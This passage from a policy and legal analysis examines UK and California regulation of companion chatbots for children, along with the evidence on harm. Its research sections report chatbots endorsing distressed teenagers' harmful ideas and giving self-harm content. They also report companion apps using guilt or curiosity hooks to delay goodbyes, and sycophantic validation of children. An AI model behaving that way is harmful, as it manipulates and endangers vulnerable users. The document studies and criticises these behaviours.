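It is unclear how far the first two measures will cover romantic role-play, and the regulations will have to settle this. CMS's *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026) reports that the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, spoke of chatbots offering "sexual or romantic role-play", but the department's July document mentions only sexual content. A character that tells a 14-year-old it loves her, without any sexual language, might be lawful under the document's wording but not under Kendall's.

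DSIT planned to publish its first regulations by the end of 2026, but those concern a ban on social media for under-16s. It promised the remaining regulations by July 2027. On December 8, DCMS opened a separate consultation on illegal content from chatbots. The consultation also covers image, video and audio generators and software that acts on a user's behalf. It closes on January 26, 2027, and regulations are to follow later that year.

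Ofcom has been gathering evidence on companion chatbots. On November 24, it published a discussion paper, *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), and research that found children and adults use chatbots for companionship.

The *Crime and Policing Act* will require coroners in England and Wales to notify Ofcom of most deaths of children aged 5 to 17 that they investigate, normally within five working days. Ofcom can then order internet companies to preserve records of what the child did online. An early order could help bereaved families by stopping a company from deleting a child's conversations with a chatbot, but only if that company has to obey such orders. The main duty on coroners was not in force when the Act passed.

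### Two laws for one conversation

| | Children's Code and UK GDPR | Online Safety Act |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | ICO | Ofcom |
| What it governs | How a company uses personal data and designs the service around it | Illegal content, content harmful to children, and how a company manages those risks |
| One-to-one chatbot without search or sharing | Covered if children are likely to use it | Generally not covered until ministers make regulations |
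| Maximum fine | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |

The UK GDPR sets a lower maximum fine of £8.7 million or 2% of turnover for some breaches, including failure to carry out a proper impact assessment. A company with £1 billion in revenue could face a fine of up to £20 million for an assessment like Snap's early ones, £40 million for using a child's data unfairly, and £100 million for breaching the Online Safety Act.

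In the example of the girl who skips lunch, the ICO could ask why the provider kept the note and what it used it for, but it is less well placed to judge whether a reply about dieting was dangerous. Ofcom is better placed to judge the reply than the use of the note, though for now it can act only if the chatbot falls within the Act. Neither regulator has an obvious rule to apply if the chatbot agrees, night after night, that her parents would never understand, because that reply is probably legal and the provider may have used her data only to answer her.

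### Objections and replies

Both laws are often criticised as vague. "Best interests" gives an engineer little guidance, and ministers have struggled to define even the social media ban. The lawyer Graham Smith recounts in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (2026) that one minister described the ban as covering interactive platforms with "an algorithm", while another suggested that it might extend to online marketplaces with messaging. But precise definitions can leave gaps. One-to-one chatbots fell outside the 2023 Act because it defined its three types of service fairly precisely.

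Parliament responded by letting ministers amend the Act by regulation. Iptegrity's *UK to have children's social media ban by summer 2027* argues that such powers are too broad. Both Houses must approve the regulations but normally cannot amend them, so the objection is reasonable, especially where the rules restrict lawful conversations.

The privacy objection is that a company has to learn more about everyone to identify children. The Code partly avoids this, because a provider can give all its users the same protection instead of checking their ages. That works for a setting such as memory, which an adult can easily turn on, but the ban on sexual role-play with under-18s still requires some form of age assurance, which is error-prone.

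Critics also worry about cost, particularly for small services. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), written for an American think tank, argues that lawmakers are copying ineffective social media measures such as age verification, content restrictions and bans. It recommends transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms instead. Parental controls would do little for a girl who is hiding her problem from her parents. The concern about small companies is stronger, and ministers can exempt some kinds of AI service from the new duties on illegal content. They should be careful about exempting companies by size alone, since a companion app with a few thousand users can be as dangerous to each of them as a large one.

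By contrast, supporters of regulation such as the Children's Commissioner (2026), who represents children's interests in England, consider the policy response too slow and want protection well beyond social media. Ofcom has replied that it must consult, gather evidence and respect human rights before it acts. Smith thinks delays were always likely because the system requires the regulator to write dozens of documents.

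Ofcom found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the Online Safety Act's duties to protect them took effect, according to the chair of a House of Lords committee in a hearing recorded in the Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026). This is a good reason not to assume that extending the Act to chatbots will make them safer, although nine months is a short time and Ofcom may enforce the duties more firmly as it gains experience.

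## What do California's design code and chatbot law require?

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 adapts the UK's Children's Code, but American courts have blocked some of its most important provisions. As of early December 2026, companies have to either estimate children's ages or give every user the protections meant for children, and they have to set children's privacy settings high by default. They do not have to write impact assessments like the ones the ICO examined in Snap's case. SB 243, California's companion chatbot law, has applied since January 2026. It requires providers to have a protocol for conversations about suicide and, for users they know are under 18, to give break reminders and limit sexual content.

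### What California took from the UK

The California legislature passed the design code unanimously. Like the UK code, it covers online services that children are likely to use and counts everyone under 18 as a child. The statute lists six indicators of likely use, and any one is enough, according to Judge Milan Smith (2026) in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*. The indicators include evidence that a significant number of children routinely use the service, advertisements aimed at children, and features such as games or cartoons. A popular general assistant would probably be covered based on the number of children who use it, even if it met none of the other indicators.

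Unlike the UK code, the Act exempts many small companies. Pozza, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Injunction on California AADC Partially Vacated*, explain that a business must meet at least one of three thresholds:

- It has more than $25 million in annual revenue, adjusted for inflation.
- It buys, sells or shares the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households.
- It earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

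A companion app with 20,000 subscribers paying $10 a month takes in $2.4 million a year. The Act does not cover such an app unless it trades in its subscribers' data.

Most of the duties resemble the UK standards on impact assessments, default settings, profiling and unnecessary data, but California went further on manipulative design. The UK's standard on nudge techniques covers only designs that weaken children's privacy. The California Act also prohibits *dark patterns* (interfaces that substantially impair a user's ability to choose) if they lead a child to do anything the company has reason to know is "materially detrimental" to the child's health or well-being. A company whose chatbot character begged a lonely girl not to log off might well have broken this rule.

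Departing from a standard in the UK code is not itself an offence, but California made its versions legal requirements. The attorney general can enforce them with penalties of up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. The maximum for a negligent violation affecting 20,000 children would be $50 million.

### Two injunctions and two appeals

NetChoice, whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix, challenged the Act in court in 2022, before it took effect. In September 2023, Judge Beth Labson Freeman blocked all of it with a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts until the court decides the case.

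In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit upheld the injunction only against the impact assessments and the provisions tied to them. California's assessments had to cover, among other things, whether a service's design could expose children to harmful content, and companies then had to plan how to reduce the risk. The judges held that this requirement regulated the companies' own speech, because they could not complete an assessment without giving opinions about content. UK law has no equivalent of this objection. An American legislature might avoid the objection by limiting assessments to how companies handle data, but that would leave out much of what makes companion chatbots risky.

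Freeman blocked the whole Act again in March 2025, in the *Order Granting Plaintiff's Second Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). This time she accepted NetChoice's broader argument that the entire Act regulates speech based on its content, because a company must look at its content to decide whether children are likely to use its service.

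The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument on March 12, 2026. NetChoice had brought a *facial challenge*, which asks a court to block a law for everyone instead of for one company, so it had to show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. California pointed out that children might use Lyft, Ticketmaster or Venmo, and that a company can check this from its audience data without examining any content. NetChoice had focused on businesses that publish content and had not gathered evidence about other businesses.

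The age estimation rule survived for a similar reason. A company can avoid estimating ages by giving every user the protections meant for children, and the state had evidence of estimation methods that require no extra data. The judges found that NetChoice had not yet proved the rule unconstitutional, but they did not hold that it was constitutional.

### Why "best interests" failed in California

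NetChoice persuaded the judges that the limits on data use and dark patterns were probably too vague. Constitutional due process requires a law to give fair notice of what it forbids, and courts apply that requirement strictly when a law may restrict speech.

California argued that "materially detrimental" has a plain meaning and gave examples such as using a child's data to connect her with an abuser or to recommend gambling. Smith called these extreme cases and asked about sleep loss, distraction and hurt feelings. The Act also referred to harm to "a child", so a company with millions of young users might be liable if only one reacted badly.

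The state wanted courts to read "best interests of children" as family courts do. Smith replied that a family court judge applies the phrase to one child after hearing detailed evidence, while a company would have to decide in advance what is best for every child who might use its service.

This reasoning also explains how the UK can use the same phrase. The ICO let Snap rewrite its assessment until it was good enough, so Snap could learn what the law required without being penalized. California's Act originally gave companies 90 days to correct a violation after a warning, but that provision depended on the impact assessments, and the courts blocked both.

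The ruling is less convincing on unnecessary data. The Act prohibited companies from collecting or keeping personal information that they did not need to provide the service, unless they had a compelling reason based on children's best interests. The prohibition is reasonably clear, since the vague words appear only in the exception. A company unsure of their meaning could comply by not relying on the exception, and the legislature could probably fix the clause by deleting it.

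The table shows the legal status of each part of the Act. It draws on Smith's opinion, Pozza and colleagues, and Loeb & Loeb's *Ninth Circuit Rules Parts of California Age-Appropriate Design Code Are Effective* (2026).

| Provision | Status in early December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessments and plans to reduce risks | Blocked | They make companies give opinions about content |
| 90 days to correct a violation | Blocked | It depends on the impact assessments |
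| Ban on using data in ways harmful to a child | Blocked | Too vague |
| Limits on profiling, unnecessary data and reuse of data | Blocked | Too vague |
| Ban on dark patterns | Blocked | Too vague |
| Age estimation, or children's protections for everyone | In force | NetChoice had not proved that it was unconstitutional |
| High-privacy default settings | In force | NetChoice did not challenge it separately |
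| Clear notices, privacy tools, and a signal when someone monitors the child | In force | NetChoice did not challenge them separately |
| Limits on collecting precise location | In force | NetChoice did not challenge them separately |
| Duty to enforce the company's own published policies | Apparently in force | The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction without discussing this duty |

The surviving provisions took effect on April 3, 2026, when the Ninth Circuit formally returned the case to Freeman. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted that California might still agree to pause enforcement, as it did when NetChoice renewed its challenge after the first appeal.

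NetChoice also has arguments left. The rule on default settings contains the phrase "best interests of children", which the judges found too vague elsewhere in the Act. Freeman must also reconsider whether the legislature would have passed the Act without the 90-day correction period. If she decides it would not have, the rest of the Act could be invalid. Individual companies can bring narrower challenges based on their own services.

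In the earlier example of the girl who stops eating lunch, the ICO could question why the provider kept a note of this. Courts blocked California's equivalent provisions. In California, the provider must still choose a high-privacy default, which probably means keeping long-term memory off until the girl asks for it. The state's general privacy law also limits companies to data that is reasonably necessary for their purposes, but the Act was supposed to give children more protection.

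### The law on addictive feeds

SB 976, passed in 2024, applies to feeds that select other users' posts based on information about the viewer. A company needs a parent's consent to show such a feed to a user it knows is a minor. Most chatbot conversations fall outside this definition, but an app that recommends characters written by other users might have a feed that meets it. The litigation matters to chatbot companies mainly because it tests which design rules are compatible with the First Amendment.

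Judge Edward Davila blocked the law's default limits on notifications at night and during school hours, and its requirement to publish annual figures on young users. California did not appeal those rulings. NetChoice appealed the rest, and in September 2025 a Ninth Circuit panel upheld most of the law. Judge Ryan Nelson (2025), in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, treated two default settings very differently, although parents could turn off either.

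One rule required platforms to hide like counts from minors. Nelson reasoned that the rule depended on the message, because a platform could show a child a post but could not tell her how many people had liked it. The court therefore applied strict scrutiny. It blocked the rule because California could instead have encouraged voluntary filters or educated families about them. Meta has since agreed, in its settlement with the states, to hide like counts by default.

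The other setting made minors' accounts private, so that only their connections could see their posts. It did not limit what a child could post or what her connections could say in reply, so the court applied a more lenient test, intermediate scrutiny, under which a rule must serve an important interest without restricting substantially more speech than necessary. The setting passed because it plausibly reduces the pull of seeking approval from strangers.

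A rule that turned off a companion chatbot's memory by default would resemble the private setting, since it would apply regardless of what the child and the chatbot discussed. A rule against telling a child that she has chatted for 50 days in a row might do more to prevent compulsive use, but it would be harder to defend because it would resemble the ban on like counts.

NetChoice could not challenge the feed rules on its members' behalf because the members' algorithms differ, so Meta, TikTok and Google sued separately. They argued that their feeds express their views about what users will find interesting, and that employees choose the algorithms' goals, such as maximising engagement. Davila (2026) was not persuaded, finding in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* that the algorithms predict what will hold a user's attention without understanding the posts, and that relying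 on such predictions expresses no message.

The companies appealed, and later in August Davila refused to suspend the feed rules during the appeal, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). From January 1, 2027, companies must treat a user as a minor unless they have reasonably determined that the user is an adult. The attorney general must define what counts as a reasonable determination. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit considered it too early to rule on this requirement, so a new challenge is likely once companies know what they have to do.

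### What SB 243 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) on October 13, 2025. The bill had narrowed over the summer. The July draft would have required companies to take reasonable steps against emotionally manipulative strategies for keeping users engaged, according to the California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025). Companies would also have had to tell users of any age, before they started and every three hours, that the chatbot was artificial. The final law omits the duty on manipulation and requires the regular reminders only for minors.

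SB 243 has no minimum company size, so it covers small companion apps that the design code does not. A video game character is exempt only if it keeps to the subject of the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. A voice assistant on a speaker loses its exemption if it sustains a relationship with the user or is likely to provoke an emotional response.

Providers must clearly state that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise mistake it for a human, so an adult using an app that plainly advertises AI companions may see no notice. Providers must always give this notice to users they know are minors. They must also warn that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

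When a provider knows that a user is a minor, it must give a reminder at least every three hours during a continuing conversation, suggesting a break and repeating that the chatbot is not human. Meta has agreed to interrupt teenagers much sooner, after 15 minutes. Given the low average use that OpenAI reports, most teenagers who use ChatGPT would probably never see the three-hour reminder.

**Suicide and self-harm.** A provider may not let a companion chatbot talk to users of any age unless it maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. Under the protocol, the provider must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. It must also publish details of the protocol on its website.

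The referral requirement is the strongest clause in California's chatbot law, but it doesn't say what the chatbot should do after the referral. A company's chatbot could refer a user for help more than 100 times, as OpenAI says ChatGPT did with Adam Raine, and resume the conversation each time. Whether that complies may depend on how strictly a court interprets the duty to prevent harmful content.

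The provider must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing known minors sexually explicit images or directly telling them to engage in sexually explicit conduct. This appears to leave out much written role-play, in which a character may describe a sexual scene without telling the child to do anything. The clause also does not cover romance.

From July 2027, providers must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, according to AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*. Each report must state how often the provider referred users to crisis services, describe its protocols, and exclude personal information.

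The number of referrals will be difficult to interpret without knowing how many users were in crisis. If a company reports 900 referrals, its software may have worked well if 1,000 users were in crisis, but it missed at least 2,100 people if 3,000 were. SB 243 requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, but it does not require companies to estimate how many cases they miss.

**Private lawsuits.** Someone who suffers an "injury in fact" because of a violation can sue, according to LegiList's *SB 243*. The minimum award is $1,000 per violation. A 15-year-old whose provider omitted one required reminder on each of 100 evenings could recover $100,000 if a court counted each evening separately, but the minimum would be $1,000 if the court treated the missing feature as a single violation. She would also have to prove that the missing reminders injured her, which would be difficult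 if she would have ignored them.

### The problem of knowing who is a child

SB 243's extra protections for minors apply only if the provider knows that the user is a minor, and the law does not require the provider to find out. A 15-year-old who registers as an adult may get no break reminders and no protection from sexual images. The suicide protocol still covers her because it applies to all users.

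The design code may partly fill this gap. If a provider estimates that an account belongs to a 15-year-old, it will have a harder time claiming later that it did not know the user was a minor. But a provider can also comply with the design code by giving all users children's privacy settings without estimating anyone's age, and so learn nothing that would trigger the duties in SB 243.

A provider also may not use personal information collected to estimate a user's age for any other purpose. It can probably still use the resulting estimate to turn on break reminders, but it would have helped if the legislature had said so.

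### The stricter bill that Newsom vetoed

On the same day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act. The bill would have banned companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviour, including encouraging self-harm or violence and engaging in sexually explicit interactions, according to the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). It also covered chatbots that put validating a child's beliefs ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety, which would have addressed sycophancy directly.

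Newsom supported the bill's aims but wrote that it "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products, as Newsday reported. He also argued that California could not prepare young people for a world full of AI by keeping them away from it, according to PYMNTS.

Industry groups had lobbied hard for the veto. In a joint letter organised by the trade group CCIA (2025), they objected that the bill's definitions were vague and its standards for what a company should know were unreasonable. Critics also said the bill would make companies and regulators decide what is factual, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). That objection has some merit when a chatbot answers political or religious questions, but very little when it tells a starving teenager she needs to lose weight.

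Newsom's worry about a ban was reasonable because the bill used the phrase "foreseeably capable". A model's replies are partly random, so a company can make dangerous ones rare but can hardly guarantee that none will occur. If a chatbot sent children ten million replies a day and one in a million encouraged self-harm, children would receive ten such replies a day. A company that knew this rate could not honestly claim that the behaviour was unforeseeable. A duty to take reasonable measures against each kind of harm, like the one SB 243 imposes for sexual content, would have addressed his objection and kept the rest of the bill.

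Newsom promised to develop a new bill in 2026. OpenAI and Common Sense Media worked together on a ballot initiative, which would have let voters pass a law directly. Bloomberg Government reported in February that the initiative would require protections for users under 18 and ban companies from selling children's data or targeting ads at them. Critics saw it as an attempt to avoid stricter rules.

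The legislature passed SB 1119, or Adam's Law, before the November election. Most of its duties have not begun yet, so SB 243 remains the main California statute on what companion chatbot providers must do.

### Other states

Some states regulate companions in general, while others have concentrated on chatbots used for mental health.

| State | What the law covers | Status | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
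| California, SB 243 | Companion chatbots, with extra duties towards known minors | In force since January 2026 | People injured by a violation |
| California, SB 1119 | Companion chatbots that children use | Most duties begin in July 2027 | Public prosecutors, children and parents |
| New York | AI companions, with disclosure and a safety protocol | In force since November 2025 | The state |
| Nevada and Utah | Chatbots used for mental health | In force | The state |
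| Oregon and Washington | Chatbots, including companions | Enacted | Private individuals as well as the state |

Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) explains that New York's disclosure and safety requirements are similar to California's, but California adds protections specifically for minors. A provider with users across the country will probably build one system that satisfies the strictest of these laws, since break reminders and crisis referrals cost little to offer everywhere. It has less reason to apply a rule nationwide if the rule would drive users away, as a ban on romantic characters would.

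Three consumer groups, the Consumer Federation of America, EPIC and Fairplay, want states to go further. Their model bill would classify chatbots as products, set liability standards and let attorneys general make safety rules. By February 2026, more than 70 organisations had endorsed it and legislators in Arizona and Vermont had introduced versions. A state that adopted it would settle by statute whether a chatbot is a product, which divides the courts in cases such as *Garcia* and the lawsuits against OpenAI.

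### Congress and the attempt to override state laws

Congress had not passed a law on companion chatbots by early December 2026. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill from October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people injured by them sue the developers in federal court.

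The federal government has also tried to limit state AI regulation. A budget bill would have banned it for ten years, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove the ban. In December, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set out a plan for challenging state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration has to persuade a court that a law is invalid or Congress to override it.

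On March 20, 2026, the White House published a legislative framework recommending that Congress prevent states from regulating AI development and from holding developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models". States could still enforce consumer protection and child protection laws. The framework also calls for federal age assurance requirements on AI services that minors are likely to use. None of this binds the states unless Congress enacts it.

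Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*, argues that SB 243's suicide protocol requirement would probably survive a legal challenge, because a company violates it by failing to build the protocol, regardless of what any user does. She expects broad duties, such as monitoring users continuously or adapting safeguards as their behaviour changes, to be harder to defend, because companies could portray them as punishment for what users do. States might therefore pass only narrow rules.

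Her concern is well founded for crimes against other people. A ban on liability for third parties' unlawful acts could help OpenAI in a case like the widow's lawsuit over the Florida State University shooting. It should matter much less when a chatbot allegedly encourages a teenager to harm himself, because suicide is generally not a crime and the child protection laws are meant to protect the teenager.

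## How strong is the evidence that chatbots harm young users?

In several tests, chatbots gave dangerous replies to users who appeared to be distressed teenagers. There is much weaker evidence that using chatbots makes teenagers in general lonelier, more depressed or more likely to harm themselves. Most trials enrolled adults, and most research on minors surveyed each child only once.

How much the strength of the evidence matters depends on what a plaintiff has to prove. To establish a duty of care, a family must show that harm was foreseeable, and a few well-documented failures may be enough. To win damages, it must also show that the chatbot injured its own child. A state suing over a promise of safety needs evidence about whether the promise was true. Under long-standing FTC policy, a company must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before advertising it, so a company that calls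 its chatbot safe for teenagers gains little by pointing out that the research is thin.

### Which teenagers confide in chatbots

Almost one in five adolescents reportedly use chatbots for mental health advice (Gotkine, 2026, *AI Chatbots Often Used by Teens for Mental Health Advice*). The reported figure was only about 3% in England (Sandle, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support*) and 34% among 1,500 American young adults (Neuroscience News, 2026, *One in Three Young Adults Turn to AI Chatbots for Mental Health*). Differences in age, date and wording probably explain much of this range.

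The survey results are more consistent about who these users are. In England, use was much higher among marginalised and vulnerable pupils, and the American young adults who sought support from chatbots had more symptoms of anxiety and depression. *I am here for you* (2025) found that chatbots with a warm, relational style appeal most to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents.

This pattern helps families prove foreseeability, because a provider should expect many of the teenagers who confide in its chatbot to be unwell. But it makes causation harder to prove, since these teenagers might have got worse even without a chatbot. The English research found that AI supplemented other sources of help rather than replacing them, which is some evidence against the worry that chatbots cut teenagers off from people.

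OpenAI's average of under 15 minutes a day for teenagers gives little information about the heaviest users. The company has also said that fewer than 2% of teenagers talk to ChatGPT for more than three hours at a stretch, according to the Thai news site posttoday (2026). If, hypothetically, ten million teenagers used it, 2% would be 200,000.

### Tests in which researchers pose as teenagers

In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (2025), Clark presented ten therapy and companion chatbots with three fictional teenagers who proposed harmful or unwise ideas. The chatbots endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals, and none of the ten opposed every idea.

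*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a 2026 review, describes similar tests. In one, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old struggling with self-harm. The chatbot gave harmful content 44% of the time, including a suicide plan. In another, a fictional girl said she wanted to join her AI friends "in eternity", similar to how Sewell Setzer wrote about coming home.

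However, the review reports that most chatbots in Common Sense Media's tests provided crisis resources, and that newer models respond much better than older ones when a teenager says explicitly that she wants to die. Companion apps may be worse than assistants. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* reports that when researchers sent more than 1,000 crisis messages to five companion apps, over half of the replies were unhelpful or risky.

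These tests are the best evidence that the danger is foreseeable. A provider that has read them can hardly claim surprise when its own chatbot makes the same mistake, and a state can use them to challenge a specific safety claim. But the researchers chose the scenarios, often because they expected problems, so a 44% failure rate does not mean that real 13-year-olds get harmful replies 44% of the time. The tests also use fictional teenagers, so they cannot measure what a bad reply does to a real one. Their results go out of date when a company replaces its model.

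### What OpenAI's figures on users in crisis can show

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many people show signs of a crisis while using ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms*.

| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
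|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |

Some people appear in more than one row. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026. If the first rate had stayed the same, that would be about 1.35 million people a week.

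OpenAI warns that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the results substantially. If its software wrongly flagged 0.05% of users, those users would make up a third of the people in the first row. The software also misses some people in crisis. OpenAI did not break the figures down by age, so outsiders cannot calculate how many of these users were children.

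The figures also cannot show whether ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. In a 2023 survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, about one in five high school students had seriously considered suicide in the previous year. A product that reaches hundreds of millions of people will receive many messages about suicide even if it has no effect on its users' mental health.

OpenAI can no longer say it did not expect suicidal users. But it published the estimates after Adam Raine's death, so his family would need earlier internal records to show what the company knew while he was using ChatGPT.

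### Apps that delay a goodbye

Some of the clearest evidence about chatbot design comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), a Harvard Business School study. It tested six popular companion apps by holding short conversations and then saying goodbye. In 37% of 1,200 goodbyes, the chatbot tried to keep the user talking with one of six tactics, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving so soon or hinting that it had something interesting to reveal.

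The researchers then tested these tactics on 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. Manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, so a company cannot assume that longer conversations mean happier customers. The tactics also made people more likely to want to leave the app for good.

GPT-4o wrote the users' messages in the test of the six apps, so the 37% is not a rate among real customers. In three other collections of chatbot conversations, users said goodbye in only 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations. If the 37% rate applied there, about 4% to 9% of all conversations would end with a manipulative reply. But people said goodbye in more than half of the longest conversations, so the most engaged users would probably encounter these tactics most often.

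Negligence law does not compensate people for spending a few extra minutes with a chatbot, and the study's experiments did not include children. The study is more useful to an attorney general trying to show that a design is unfair, or to a family that already has evidence of serious harm and wants to show that the app encouraged compulsive use.

### Does regular use make people lonelier?

De Freitas and colleagues found that short conversations with AI companions reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person did, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a six-week randomised trial with university students, loneliness fell faster and mood improved more among those who used a wellness chatbot than in the control group. That chatbot was designed to support well-being, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of a romantic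 character on an entertainment app.

Other trials have found less benefit. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes one in which 183 people either chatted with a companion every day for 21 days or played word games. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these trials, which came from OpenAI and MIT. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. By the end, people assigned to personal conversations were slightly lonelier than those assigned to open-ended ones, but less emotionally dependent on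 the chatbot.

Critics of chatbots usually cite another finding from this trial, that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This held after the researchers adjusted for how lonely and sociable people were at the start. But people chose how long to talk, so a breakup in the second week, for example, could have made someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to ChatGPT. The researchers' preregistered questions concerned voice and topic, not time, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

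Average loneliness fell slightly during the four-week trial, but there was no group without a chatbot, so the drop may have had nothing to do with ChatGPT. Participants were 40 years old on average and used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day, and 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot. Their situation was very different from that of a teenager who talks to one character for hours every night.

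Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants. A browser extension blocked the services for two weeks in one group and one day in the other. The two-week group became less lonely by about a tenth of a standard deviation, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. They also saw more people in person, and some asked friends or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI. Their mood and broader well-being did not change significantly.

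This is better evidence of cause, because participants were randomly assigned to give up AI for either one day or two weeks. But they knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness, and 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so the trial is better evidence about replacing everyday contact than about falling in love with a character. The effect also did not depend on how much time people normally spent with AI each day, which is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which heavier use causes more loneliness.

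Two observational studies followed people for about a year. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries. Using chatbots socially predicted more loneliness later when the researchers measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation. When they used a broader measure of social connection, they found only that feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later. They urged caution because the analysis was exploratory.

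For *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again a year later. People who kept up intense or intimate use had lower well-being, apparently because they spent less time with other people. The associations were small, and the researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, so they cannot tell which change came first. Heavy users were less likely to take the second survey, and a quarter of those who did had stopped using chatbots, which suggests that many people stop without much difficulty.

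### What researchers know about minors

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on adolescents, found that most of the studies were cross-sectional, meaning they measured each participant at a single point in time. Such studies can show that depressed teenagers use chatbots more, but not whether the depression or the chatbot use came first.

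The review describes one study that followed adolescents in China. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, partly because the adolescents wanted to escape their feelings or find company. Dependence did not predict worse mental health. This is the most direct evidence on which comes first, and it favours the companies. But it is only one study, and an average across ordinary users could easily miss severe harm to a few.

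Why people use chatbots also seems to matter. In a study of young adults, those who used AI for emotional support had more depression and anxiety, while those who used it to learn had less. This weakens the claim that chatbots are harmful in general. It also weakens a company's defence that most teenagers use its product for homework, because those users are not the main concern.

The review also covers experiments on influence. In one, adolescents took more risks when an avatar encouraged them to and fewer when it discouraged them. In another, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people surer they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to accept responsibility. Neither measured lasting harm, but they make it more plausible that a chatbot can change what a user does.

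Doctors have described patients who became psychotic during intense chatbot use. Such reports can identify a danger early, but they have no comparison group. Psychosis often begins in late adolescence or early adulthood, when chatbot use is also most common, so some young people would become ill while using a chatbot by coincidence. Collections of reports can also look stronger than they are. For example, the table of "cases" in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* includes a survey of 1,004 students and a theoretical article. Another review, *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, concludes that researchers have documented dependency and social withdrawal in some groups of users, but have not measured how much harm chatbots cause across the population.

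### The comparison with social media

Researchers have studied social media for much longer than chatbots and still disagree about whether it harms young users. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. The same year, the US Surgeon General warned that it could not be considered safe enough for children on the available evidence. These statements are compatible, because research can fail to prove harm without proving safety.

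Trials of social media also found small effects. The economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 US election. Emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations among people who left Facebook and by 0.04 among those who left Instagram. These effects are even smaller than the change in loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found, although the trials measured different outcomes.

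Juries still ruled against Meta because they were deciding different questions from the scientific one. The Los Angeles jury decided whether two companies' negligence was a substantial factor in one woman's harm, and the New Mexico jury whether Meta had misled the public. In both kinds of case, a company's own documents can matter more than an average effect across millions of users.

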